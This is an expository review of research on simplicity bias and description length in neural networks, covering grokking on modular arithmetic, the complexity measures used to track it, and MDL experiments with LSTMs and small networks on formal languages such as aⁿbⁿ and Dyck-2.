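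They proved that guess and check gets worse as the layers widen, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the measurements. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent recovers the matrix in such cases, so they regard this as the first proof that some networks need gradient descent to generalize. With two layers and no activation function, guess and check fails because each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms. As the layers widen, the entries become independent Gaussian numbers, so measuring some of them gives no information about the others.

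Depth has the opposite effect. They proved that, for layers with a suitable normalization and no activation function, guess and check improves as layers are added, until it recovers the matrix perfectly. A product of many random matrices tends to be dominated by a single direction, so deep networks produce matrices close to rank 1 before any training. In their experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

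### Small networks inside large ones

The volume hypothesis has better support when a small network could explain the data. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a network of width W and depth D with weights drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the training data. They call this learner the "dumbest possible" because it doesn't select for simplicity.

The idea is easiest to follow if each weight can take only q values, the case that Buzaglo and colleagues analyzed in 2024. Suppose that a small network, with width w and the same depth D as the large one, computes the right function. The large network, with width W, computes it too if w units in each layer copy the small network and give zero weight to the other units. This fixes about wW weights per layer, because each of the w units has an incoming connection from all W units in the layer below. The remaining weights can take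 any value, as long as the output gives zero weight to the extra units. A random setting of the weights therefore computes the right function with probability at least about q^(−wWD), which corresponds to wWD · log2 q bits.

For w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, this fixes 100,000 of the 10 million weights. With 16 possible values per weight, fixing them takes 400,000 bits, and the formula for rules with short descriptions guarantees an error below 10% after about 2.8 million examples. In classical theory, the bound would depend on all 10 million weights. But the small network has only about 1,000 weights, or 4,000 bits. The volume argument fixes 100 times as many weights, almost all of them to switch off connections from units that the function doesn't need.

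With continuous weights, an exact copy has zero probability, so Madhow and Wang proved that a whole neighborhood of weights around the copy also works. Up to logarithmic factors, their general bound on the error is proportional to wdWD/n, where d is the depth of the small network and n is the number of examples. The bound grows with W, which is consistent with the finding by Alexander and colleagues that guess and check fails for very wide layers when data are limited.

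The theorem also allows an adversary to corrupt a share ε of the labels. The random network has to reproduce those wrong labels, but its error rate on new examples is still at most on the order of Wε, where W is the network's width, if the depth grows suitably with the amount of data. For a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels this is 10, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Nobody can run this learner on a realistic network, so the theorem concerns what gradient descent could inherit from the architecture, not what it does inherit.

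### Which feature a network uses

A preference for simplicity can also lead to the wrong rule. A network that has to tell water birds from land birds can look at the bird or at the background, and the background is easier to learn. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues treat this choice as a two-part code. If a model takes L bits to describe and then ℓ bits per label, the total for N examples is L + Nℓ. The simpler of two models has the shorter total until

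N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex),

and the more accurate one has the shorter total after that. For example, if the background rule takes 50 bits and then 0.8 bits per label, while the bird rule takes 2,000 bits and then 0.1 bits per label, the totals are equal at about 2,800 examples.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits, labeled by whether the digit is at least 5. Each digit is red or green, and each image belongs to one of two groups, which pair the colors with the labels in opposite ways. A column of pixels at the edge can also hold a watermark, a random pattern from a set specific to the image's group.

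In one setup, three quarters of the images came from the same group and there was no watermark. The shape of the digit predicts every label, while color alone predicts 75% of them. Using only color leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. The theory predicts that networks use color when they have little data and shape when they have more.

In the other setup, the groups were equally large, so color alone did not predict the label. Because 15% of the labels disagreed with the digit, shape alone left 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. A network that has memorized all 100 watermarks can identify the group, and the group and color together determine the label. The theory predicts that networks rely on shape for moderate amounts of data and on the watermark for large amounts.

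Marty and colleagues estimated L for each feature as the prequential regret on images with the other features scrambled. They then trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on the original images and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature between images. Across different noise levels and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

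In the setup with watermarks, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at a moderate amount of data. Beyond that point, more data made the network depend more on a cue that would fail on images from a new group. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can act as regularization.

The theory predicts a sudden switch from one feature to the other, but the networks changed gradually and used both for a while. Marty and colleagues attribute this to their candidate models, which each use one type of feature, whereas a real network can mix them. They tested only small, fully connected networks on simple images, because every point on a learning curve requires training from scratch. They also used a little weight decay and stopped training early, so the networks' preference for simplicity didn't come entirely from plain gradient descent.

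The estimate of L also limits what we can conclude from the correlation. The experiment counts a feature as simple if a network learns it from few examples, so it uses learning speed on isolated features to predict which feature a network uses when several are present. This prediction is useful, but a network that learns a feature quickly does not necessarily end up with weights that have a short description.

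### Simple versus short

The mathematician Daniel Murfet argues in *Simple versus Short* that a preference for large volumes is not simply a preference for short descriptions. He considers Bayesian learning. With n examples, the posterior distribution over the weights concentrates where

n · loss + λ log n

is small. Here λ is the local learning coefficient. In classical models it is half the number of parameters, so a lower λ means a shorter description, but neural networks aren't classical models.

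Murfet's example is a learner that looks for a program to reproduce some observed outputs. The program runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads the program's code from a tape and carries it out. He allows the machine to misread each symbol of the code with a small probability. Programs then become points in a continuous space, like settings of weights, and the shape of the loss around a program depends on how the program uses each symbol:

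1. Suppose the machine misreads one particular symbol with probability h each time it reads it.
2. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the probability of a wrong output grows in proportion to h, and the loss in proportion to h². The symbol adds ½ to λ.
3. If the program still gives the right output after any single misreading, a wrong output requires at least two. Its probability then grows at most like h², and the loss like h⁴. The symbol adds at most ¼ to λ.

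With a million examples, an ordinary symbol adds 10 bits to λ log2 n and a protected one adds at most 5. The Bayesian learner therefore assigns higher probability to a program that corrects its own errors than to an equally long and equally accurate one that doesn't. It could even favor a longer program, because if the contributions simply add up, 100 ordinary symbols give a λ of 50 and 150 protected symbols give at most 37.5. A program can gain this protection by running its calculation several times and taking a majority vote, which makes it slower.

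This doesn't contradict the bound on P(f). A function that many weight settings compute does have a short program, consisting of a description of the network and a codeword. But that program finds the function by going through all the weight settings, which would take impossibly long. The trained network doesn't do this search, and it may compute a simple function by a long and redundant method. Urdshals and colleagues' later theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because λ log n is a length under a code built from volumes, not the length of a program.

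A commenter on the post objected that Bayesian statistics with typical models does favor short descriptions, and that neural networks only require some caveats. Murfet replied that classical models aren't typical when the subject is neural networks, and that carrying intuitions over from them has often misled researchers. He guesses that the real biases of training are "much more interesting and complex" than something like description length.

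The example involves neither a neural network nor gradient descent, and Murfet says that nobody understands how Bayesian learning relates to the training of networks. Nobody knows whether training favors error correction either, though he suggests backup heads as a possible case. These are attention heads that take over a task when researchers disable the heads that normally perform it.

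## Grokking: complexity that rises with memorization and falls with generalization

In grokking, a network moves from memorized answers to a rule while its training data stay the same, so grokking is a good test of whether training favors short descriptions. Researchers at OpenAI noticed the effect by accident, according to *Training Neural Networks to Grok* in Communications of the ACM. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022, after training small Transformers on part of a table of modular arithmetic, such as addition modulo 97, and testing them on the missing entries. The networks soon got every training example right but did no better than chance on the missing entries. After much more training, their test accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

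The network predicts its training labels almost perfectly both before and after this jump, so any difference in the total length of a two-part code has to come from the weights.

### The rule that the network learns

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer Transformer adds numbers modulo a prime p. The network represents each number a by the waves cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p for a few whole numbers k, its key frequencies. It multiplies the waves of the two inputs to get

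cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the corresponding sine. It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), summed over the key frequencies. The correct answer gets the highest score because every cosine is then 1. The network never has to calculate a remainder, since the waves repeat every p steps.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbors. With p = 97 and k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.998. If the network also uses k = 40, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.87. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found that about four frequencies held 90% of the power in their Transformers' embedding (the table that turns each number into a list of values).

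Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization, formation of the rule, and cleanup, and tracked these phases with two progress measures. The restricted loss uses only the parts of the scores that come from the key frequencies, so it falls as the rule forms. The excluded loss leaves out those parts, so it rises as the memorized answers disappear.

Mehendale and Chopra calculated the restricted and excluded losses for 29 Transformers that generalized on addition modulo 97. All 29 fitted their training set, 30% of the addition table, within 250 steps. Test accuracy reached 95%, which they call the onset, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The restricted loss had fallen halfway about 1,970 steps before the onset, and the excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,030 steps before it. So the rule formed before the memorized answers faded, and for a while the networks held both.

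### Compressing the weights

If a network replaces a list of answers with a rule, its weights should take fewer bits to describe. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tested this on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. They trained Transformers with one or two layers on 20% or 30% of each operation's table.

A file compressor such as bzip2 isn't much use on the raw weights, because the compressed size hardly changes during training. The weights start as random numbers, and training adds more randomness. Most of this noise doesn't affect the predictions, but a lossless compressor has to preserve it. No general method can remove it, because no algorithm can always decide whether information is random.

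Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette had faced a similar problem in 2014 when they measured the complexity of a simulation of two mixing liquids. They blurred each state before compressing it, but the amount of blurring was arbitrary. For a neural network, the loss can settle which details matter. DeMoss and colleagues used this to coarse-grain the weights as follows:

1. They broke each weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength (its singular value), and kept only the strongest patterns, up to a fraction τ of the total strength. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, while k patterns take 640k numbers, so this step helps only if 102 or fewer patterns are enough.
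2. They rounded the remaining numbers to multiples of Δ.
3. They checked that the training loss had changed by less than ε, and rejected the result otherwise.
4. They compressed the result with bzip2 and recorded its size.
5. They repeated this for other values of τ and Δ, which an automatic search suggested, and kept the smallest file.

By the MDL principle, the best ε minimizes the total bits for the weights and labels. The main plots instead use ε = 1, which allows an extra nat of loss. That adds 1.44 bits per label, or about 3.7 kbit for the 2,554 training examples in the addition task. This tolerance shortens the total description if it removes more than 3.7 kbit from the weights.

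### The rise and fall

The compressed size rose as the networks memorized their training examples and fell as they generalized. The rise makes sense because an untrained network predicts about as badly as one with all its weights set to zero, so coarse-graining can probably remove almost everything from it. In networks without any regularization, the size also rose during memorization, but it stayed high and the networks never generalized. (On subtraction and division, the training of these networks collapsed during memorization.)

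This pattern is visible only when the weights are compressed fairly tightly. Rounding alone gave sizes about twice as large and did not show the rise and fall on addition and subtraction in networks with weight decay. The full procedure compressed the weights 30 to 40 times better than bzip2 alone.

DeMoss and colleagues also designed a regularizer to make networks more compressible. It combines weight decay, random noise added to the weights during training (as in Hinton and van Camp's method, but with the same noise level for every weight) and a penalty on spectral entropy,

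H = −Σ s_i ln s_i,

where the s_i are a matrix's singular values divided by their sum. The exponential of H is the matrix's effective rank. It is 10 for a matrix with ten equal singular values and close to 1 if one singular value dominates. The regularizer caused grokking on all four tasks, and it gave smaller weights files and shorter total descriptions than weight decay alone.

The paper plots the compressed sizes but doesn't list them, so the network's size here is a rough estimate. The one-layer Transformer has about 226,000 weights, or 7.2 Mbit at 32 bits each. If bzip2 shrinks them as little as gzip shrank the Transformer of Delétang and colleagues, then the coarse-grained network, which compresses 30 to 40 times better, takes about 170 to 220 kbit. A plain list of the training labels for addition takes 17 kbit, and the full table takes 87 kbit. So the coarse-grained network probably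 still takes more bits than the data it was trained on.

This would explain why every bound on test error in the paper is vacuous, even for the most compressible networks. With 2,554 examples, a non-vacuous bound requires a description of at most about 7,300 bits, less than half the length of the list of labels. DeMoss and colleagues attribute the vacuous bounds to the size of the networks and the small datasets.

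Weight decay and a penalty on rank make weights easier to compress whether or not a network learns a rule, so they could cause both the fall in size and the generalization. The comparison with unregularized networks doesn't rule this out. A better control is a network with the same regularization that memorizes without generalizing.

### Other ways of measuring complexity

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is the most common measure of complexity in research on grokking. A smaller norm means a shorter description under Hinton and van Camp's simplest code, but the norm depends on the scale of the weights. In a blog post about their paper, DeMoss and colleagues point out that a network whose weights are all 10 is no more complicated than one whose weights are all 1. If a weight lies between 0 and λ and the code rounds it to multiples of δ, storing the weight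 takes log2(λ/δ) bits. Weight decay limits λ but not δ, so a network can still store information in the fine details of small weights.

Varma and colleagues (2023) instead explain grokking by circuit efficiency, which compares the size of a network's output scores with the norm of its weights. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while a rule needs the same weights however many examples there are. On a large enough training set, the rule therefore produces equally large scores with smaller weights, and weight decay pushes the network toward it. In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, an introduction to this work, Welsh highlights two of its findings. In ungrokking, a network that had generalized perfectly can fall back to low test accuracy when researchers continue training it on too few examples. In semi-grokking, a delayed rise in accuracy stops partway. The MDL principle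 predicts something similar, since a list of the examples is shorter than a rule when there are few of them.

#### The linear mapping number

In *Grokking as Compression* (2023), Liu, Zhong and Tegmark measured the complexity of the function a network computes rather than that of its weights. Their measure, the linear mapping number (LMN), estimates how many separate linear maps the network needs to handle its inputs. For each pair of inputs, they took 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line from one to the other and scored, from 0 to 1, how close to a straight line the output stayed. They arranged the scores in a matrix, divided the absolute values of its eigenvalues by their sum, and calculated the entropy S of the results in bits. The LMN is 2^S. If the inputs fall into c groups of equal size, each with its own linear map and no similarity between groups, the LMN is c.

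"Grokking as Compression" trained small fully connected networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on XOR of two five-digit binary numbers, which compares the numbers digit by digit. The linear mapping number (LMN), a measure of network complexity, fell steadily between memorization and generalization. Its relationship with the test loss was nearly linear, while the weight norm's was much more complicated.

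On XOR, the LMN rose again after generalization, then fell, with turning points at about 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between two ways of handling each digit. It can treat the four pairs of digits separately, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 cases, or treat 0,1 and 1,0 alike, which gives 5 × 3 = 15. They left a closer examination for later work.

The LMN falls visibly only when Liu and colleagues measure it from the first hidden layer to the output. It also isn't a usable code length. They interpret the information in a network as roughly the LMN times the size of one linear map. For XOR, that is 15 maps of 3,200 numbers each, or 48,000 numbers, but there are only about 13,200 weights between the same two layers.

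#### Volume and repeated patterns

The local learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of weight settings within a loss tolerance shrinks as that tolerance is lowered. It also tracked test performance in an experiment on modular addition. Theory predicts this link for Bayesian learning as the number of examples grows. In grokking, the examples are fixed and only the number of training steps grows, so the theory doesn't directly predict the result.

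*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* includes an artificial learner that makes this trade-off explicit. The learner has one weight for each pair of frequencies, 9,409 in all, and is penalized for every nonzero weight. The paper uses half the number of nonzero weights as a proxy for the learning coefficient. This proxy is about 4,700 for a memorizing solution, which uses the whole grid, and about 49 for the rule for addition, which needs only the 97 weights on the diagonal. The penalty itself produces the sudden switch from memorization to the rule, and the paper says this proves nothing about gradient descent.

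The paper's other measure scores real weights by looking for repeated patterns. It rounds each weight to one of four levels, depending on which quarter of its layer's weights it falls in, and cuts the rounded matrices into 4 × 4 blocks. Each type of block gets a complexity from a table that researchers built by running a huge number of small Turing machines. A block counts as simple if many of these machines print it, and further copies of a block add very little to the total. The total stayed high during memorization and dropped sharply as test accuracy rose.

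Two controls make this result more convincing. In networks trained on random labels, the score stayed high. When the researchers shuffled the weights of a network that had generalized, the score returned almost to its starting level, so the score depends on how the weights are arranged and not just on their sizes. However, the rounded network used to compute the score doesn't have to work, so the score isn't the description length of a working network.

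The table summarizes the measures. It also includes the effective rank, which Mehendale and Chopra used to study timing.

| Measure | What it responds to | Around generalization | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of coarse-grained weights | Bits needed to keep the training loss | Falls with the rise in test accuracy | Regularization also lowers it |
| Weight norm | Size of the weights | Often falls with weight decay, can grow without it | Depends on scale |
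| Circuit efficiency | Output scores relative to the weight norm | Favors the rule on large training sets | Also relies on the norm |
| Linear mapping number | Bends in the function between inputs | Falls before the jump | Informative for only one layer |
| Local learning coefficient | Volume of good weight settings | Follows test performance | Estimates depend on settings |
| Block patterns | Repetition in rounded weights | Falls with the rise in test accuracy | Doesn't test the rounded network |
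| Effective rank | Number of strong directions in a matrix | Falls during or after the jump | Also depends on the optimizer |

### Whether compression comes first

If compression causes generalization, it should start before test accuracy rises. The linear mapping number behaves this way, but the effective rank doesn't. In the Transformers of Mehendale and Chopra, the effective rank of one weight matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after the onset of generalization, whether the onset came at step 6,500 or step 21,000. In 28 of the 29 networks, this drop began only after test accuracy had reached 10%.

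Seven of Mehendale and Chopra's Transformers with weight decay memorized their training set and never generalized, which provided a control that the unregularized networks couldn't. After step 4,000, their effective rank fell by 15% to 23%, compared with about 60% in the networks that generalized. Mehendale and Chopra excluded the earlier steps because weight decay had by then shrunk the random starting weights to 2% of their size, which lowered the rank in every network. Some of the early fall in complexity therefore comes only from the random starting weights shrinking.

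To test the cause directly, they limited the rank of a weight matrix from the start of training by writing it as a product of two thinner matrices. Training a product changes the speed of learning by itself, so the control was a product with no limit on its rank. The generalizing Transformers need only about 13 directions in the matrix that feeds the hidden units and 8 in the embedding. Limiting the matrix that feeds the hidden units to rank 32 barely changed the average onset of generalization, which was step 14,350 compared with 14,100 in the control. With a limit of 16, only three of five networks generalized. Limits on the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalizing, including some runs that were allowed four times as many directions as the final solution needs.

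The control also showed that limiting the rank slowed learning in a fully connected network with one hidden layer. The onset came at about step 1,700 with the product without a limit, and at step 4,100 with a limit of 32. Without the control, the limit would have looked like strong evidence that low rank helps, because it brought the onset forward from about step 12,500.

These experiments show that forcing low rank doesn't speed up grokking. They don't rule out a role for description length, because a matrix can have a short description without having low rank. DeMoss and colleagues suggest that a network may need large capacity to find a good solution, even if the solution is simple.

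#### Margins and code length

The fully connected network also shows how a measure of complexity can fall while the function stays equally complex. Around the onset, the network needed 110 of the 128 directions in its first weight matrix to keep 99% of its test accuracy, and by step 20,000 it needed only 65. But keeping its output scores within 10% took about 122 directions both before the onset and at step 20,000. By then, the margin between the correct answer's score and the best wrong one had more than quadrupled, so Mehendale and Chopra could delete more directions before any prediction changed. In the Transformers, by contrast, the number of directions needed to preserve the scores also fell, from 27–53 per matrix to 9–14.

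The compressed size that DeMoss and colleagues measure probably depends on the margin too, because a network with a large margin can keep a low loss after coarser rounding. It is still a valid code length, since a network whose weights can be rounded more coarsely takes fewer bits to send, whatever the reason. But a smaller compressed size doesn't prove that the network has switched to a simpler function.

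#### Generalization without a shrinking norm

Some networks grok without a penalty on large weights. Mehendale and Chopra's fully connected network generalized after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. At their default weight decay of 0.01, the norm of its first weight matrix grew from about 158 at the start to 726 at step 20,000 and 1,040 at the end. DeMoss and colleagues' unregularized Transformers never generalized, so the need for regularization depends on the architecture, the loss, or both. *Grokking beyond the Euclidean norm of model parameters* (Notsawo Junior, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) reports that penalties favoring other properties, such as sparsity or low rank, can also cause grokking, and that the norm can grow while the network generalizes.

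Kumar and colleagues (2024) explain the delay as a transition from lazy to rich training, which need not make the weights easier to describe. In lazy training, the weights hardly move, and the network fits its examples by recombining features that its random starting weights already compute. In rich training, it learns new features, and test accuracy rises if these suit the task.

The effective rank can also change after test accuracy reaches 100%. The fully connected network had reached that accuracy by step 20,000, when its effective rank was 115. Mehendale and Chopra then continued training with different values of a small optimizer constant that affects step size. The rank ended at 118 with one value and at 95 with another.

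The evidence from Transformers with weight decay fits an account in which the rule forms alongside the memorized answers, and then, as those answers disappear, test accuracy rises and the description of the weights gets shorter. The fully connected network learned the rule without any fall in rank. The claim that generalization is compression is therefore too strong.

### Beyond modular arithmetic

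Most of this evidence comes from very small tasks with exact answers. In a review of his own work attached to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says the network was unusually easy to understand because the model was small and the task was clean. Mehendale and Chopra acknowledge that all their tasks are modular arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) demonstrated grokking on other kinds of data, but that doesn't show that description length falls there too.

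The 48-layer Transformer in *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* is much larger but still learns modular arithmetic. After it generalized, the researchers could skip the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 with almost no loss of accuracy. (The paper's settings imply about 150 million weights, although its text speaks of more than 1.5 billion.)

*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) extends the measurements to networks with up to a billion weights. Its estimate of algorithmic complexity fell as the networks learned and generalized, rose when they overfitted, and tracked grokking.

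Language models seem to behave differently. In the Pythia models, both of Urdshals and colleagues' complexity measures rose over much of training, while the models were getting better at predicting text. This doesn't strictly conflict with the grokking result, which used a different measure. But one would expect complexity to rise on data with no single short rule, because a language model has to learn many facts and patterns, and each one adds bits to its weights even if it shortens the total description.

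Large language models also rarely go through the stage that makes grokking possible, because they don't have the capacity to memorize all of their training text before finding its patterns. They could still grok a part of the data that they see many times, such as a small set of arithmetic problems, but this would hardly change the overall loss.

### The distance to the shortest program

The method that the Transformers learn for addition has a short description. This Python program prints the whole table modulo 97 using two frequencies:

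`from math import*;[print(max(range(97),key=lambda c:sum(cos(2*pi*k*(a+b-c)/97)for k in(1,40))))for a in range(97)for b in range(97)]`

The program that adds using waves has 132 characters, or 1,056 bits, compared with 440 bits for the program that calculates the remainder directly. Using waves is a roundabout way to add, but it makes the program only 616 bits longer.

The weights that implement this method take far more bits to describe. In Mehendale and Chopra's Transformers after generalization, about 8 directions are enough for the embedding, 13 and 9 for the matrices into and out of the hidden units, and 9 for the output matrix. Writing the four matrices this way takes about 17,900 numbers instead of 155,900. A plain list of the training labels takes 18.6 kbit, so this description, which leaves out the attention weights, would be shorter only if each number took about one bit or less.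 It would be shorter than a list of the full table only if each number took at most 3.5 bits.

A prequential code that uses the same network is much shorter. The receiver gets 30% of the table as a plain list and trains the network on it until the network generalizes, after which the rest of the table takes almost no bits. The total is little more than 18.6 kbit, under a third of the 62.1 kbit for the full list. The network has therefore found a real pattern, even though a low-rank code for its weights is too long to show it.

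Much of the remaining length comes from the code. A low-rank code stores a separate value for each of the 97 numbers in every direction of the embedding, although these values follow waves that a formula could generate from a frequency, an amplitude and a phase. A code designed for waves would be far shorter, but designing it requires already knowing the solution. More training does little to shorten the low-rank code, because the number of directions levels off within a few thousand steps of the onset.

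## Tests against a known shortest solution

A 440-bit program can add modulo 97, but a comparably short set of weights is much harder to find. For a few other small tasks, researchers have built a compact network by hand or found one by search, and checked that it is correct. They can therefore measure how much longer a trained network's description is than the compact network's.

Training can fail to find the short network for three reasons. A different network may score better on the training objective. The short network may score best, but the optimizer may not reach it. Or the training set may be so small that its shortest description isn't the rule that produced it.

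### Counting with an LSTM

The language aⁿbⁿ consists of all strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, used it to test how an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a small memory, predicts the next symbol. The number of a's can't be known in advance, but after the first b the rest of the string is determined, including where it ends.

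Lan and colleagues first built a correct LSTM by hand, with three numbers in its memory. One goes up by 1 for every a and down by 1 for every b, and the other two hold constants that the output layer needs. Exact counting requires the LSTM's gates, which multiply signals by a number between 0 and 1, to be very close to 0 or 1. Gates get that close only for large inputs, so they set many of the weights to 127 or more. The network made no mistakes up to n = 1,500, and its construction guarantees that it is correct for every n.

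They then trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the random seed, the starting weights and the standard methods for preventing overfitting. L1 adds a penalty to the loss based on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and L2, like weight decay, penalizes the sum of their squares. Dropout switches off random units during training, and early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out strings stops improving.

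Lan and colleagues selected the network with the lowest loss on held-out strings, which went up to n = 71. It had been trained on strings up to n = 21, with early stopping but no penalty or dropout. It handled every string up to n = 72, but from n = 73, just past the range used to select it, it began to accept strings with one b too few. On the test up to n = 1,500, it predicted 77.3% of the determined symbols correctly. The network keeps an approximate count in one of its memory values.

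To see whether the objective was at fault, they compared the two networks under several objectives. The table gives the lowest training value they found near each network, where λ is the strength of the penalty.

| Objective | Near the correct network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy + L1, λ = 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy + L2, λ = 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
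| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Cross-entropy alone hardly separates the trained and correct networks. One network trained without early stopping reached a training cross-entropy of 0.357, slightly lower than the correct network's, but its test accuracy was only 65%. The correct network gives each symbol its true probability, but a sample of 950 strings never has exactly the true proportions, so a network that fits the sample's chance deviations can get a lower cross-entropy on the training set.

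L1 and L2 regularization make the problem worse because they penalize the large weights that exact counting needs. The MDL objective instead penalizes the number of bits needed to write each weight. It encodes a weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign, then the numerator and the denominator. A whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits, made up of k ones, a zero, and the digits themselves. The weight 127 therefore takes 19 bits, while 0.382, or 191/500, takes 37. Under this code, the correct network scores about 2,000 bits lower than the trained one, and nearly all of the difference is in the weights.

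Lan and colleagues also claim that the correct network is an optimum of the MDL objective and not of the others. They moved its weights along two random directions and calculated each objective at 2,601 points. The correct network had the lowest value for MDL, but other networks had the lowest values for L1 and L2. The accuracy of those networks depended on the strength of the penalty. For L1, it was 100% with the weakest penalty and 0% with the strongest.

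The MDL half of this test is weaker than it sounds. Most of the correct network's weights are zeros or other short fractions, and a step in a random direction turns them into long ones. A network that made wrong predictions but had equally short fractions as weights could pass the same test. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out networks with a better MDL score and worse predictions elsewhere. Comparing the two finished networks gives better evidence, and a wider search would give stronger evidence than either.

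### Six small languages

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, ran such a search. The team includes Lan, Chemla and Katzir. They used six languages:

- aⁿbⁿ, and Dyck-1, the language of well-matched parentheses, which each need one counter.
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two counters.
- Dyck-2, with parentheses and square brackets, which needs a stack (a memory that returns the most recent item first).
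- Arithmetic, with nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), which also needs a stack.
- Toy-English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep" and relative clauses.

Their networks are small graphs in which any unit can connect to any other and can have its own activation function. The code describes the units, their types and activations, the connections, and the weights as fractions. It uses fractions because small numbers aren't necessarily simple. Abudy and colleagues compare 0.1, which is 1/10, with 0.02234, which is 1117/50,000. By the rule above, the first takes 13 bits and the second, though smaller, takes 57.

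Each language had a reference network that matches the true probabilities. The networks for Arithmetic and Toy-English were built by hand, and the others came from evolutionary searches. The search that produced the Dyck-1 network minimized description length, so that objective can be used to find a correct network as well as to recognize one.

Because the length of a fraction changes in jumps, gradient descent can't minimize this objective. Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly picks two networks, copies the better one with a random mutation and deletes the worse one. They put one copy of the reference network into the starting population, so the experiment tests whether an objective keeps a correct solution and provides little evidence about finding one. They list a single random seed in their settings.

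The table gives the length in bits of the network that each objective selected. The percentage in brackets is how far that network's score on test strings is above the best possible score.

| Language | Reference | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) | 736 (0.6%) |
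| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
| Arithmetic | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
| Toy-English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

On aⁿbⁿ, the L1 network encodes the 500 training strings in 34 fewer bits than the reference, but describing the network itself takes 321 more bits. The L1 objective includes the 34-bit saving but not the 321 extra bits. The lengths in the last column are not very informative, because Abudy and colleagues capped these networks at three times the length of the reference and all six ended up just above the cap.

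In four of the six languages, L1 and L2 would have failed at any penalty strength, because the networks they selected had both a smaller penalty and a lower training loss than the reference. On Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, the selected networks had larger penalties than the reference, so a stronger setting might have kept it.

Much of the overfitting came from new units and connections. When Abudy and colleagues allowed mutations only in the weights in a second experiment, the networks trained with each objective scored within 1.3% of the best possible score on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1. The differences remained on the harder languages. On Dyck-2, the MDL network matched the best score, while the L1 network was 2.8% above it, the L2 network 11.2%, and the network with no penalty 19.5%.

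The search also cut the hand-built Arithmetic network from 967 bits to 431 with no drop in performance on the test strings. (Its score of −0.4% is slightly better than the true grammar's, which is possible because the test set is finite.) A hand-built network can therefore be far from the shortest, and a gap measured against one can be too small.

### When the shortest description is wrong

On Dyck-2, the MDL search moved from a correct network to a slightly wrong one that scored better on the search's objective. The table gives the two parts of the code and their total for the 500 training strings.

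| Dyck-2 network | Bits for the network | Bits for the strings | Total | Above best test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 579 | 2,121.5 | 2,700.5 | 0.0% |
| MDL, only weights can change | 490 | 2,121.5 | 2,611.5 | 0.0% |
| MDL, everything can change | 327 | 2,130.3 | 2,457.3 | 2.0% |

The 327-bit network saves 243 bits in total compared with the reference and 154 compared with the shorter correct network, though it needs 9 more bits to encode the strings. With only 500 strings, a small mistake about the language adds fewer bits than the extra network structure needed to avoid it.

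More data would reverse this. The 490-bit network is 163 bits longer, and the smaller network loses 9 bits per 500 strings, so it would take about 9,300 strings to make up the difference. The smaller network loses about 0.05 bits per test string, and at that rate it would take about 3,300. Both figures assume that no correct network is shorter than 490 bits. The test strings for Dyck-2 have at most 10 symbols, while the training strings could have up to 200, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how the smaller network does on long strings.

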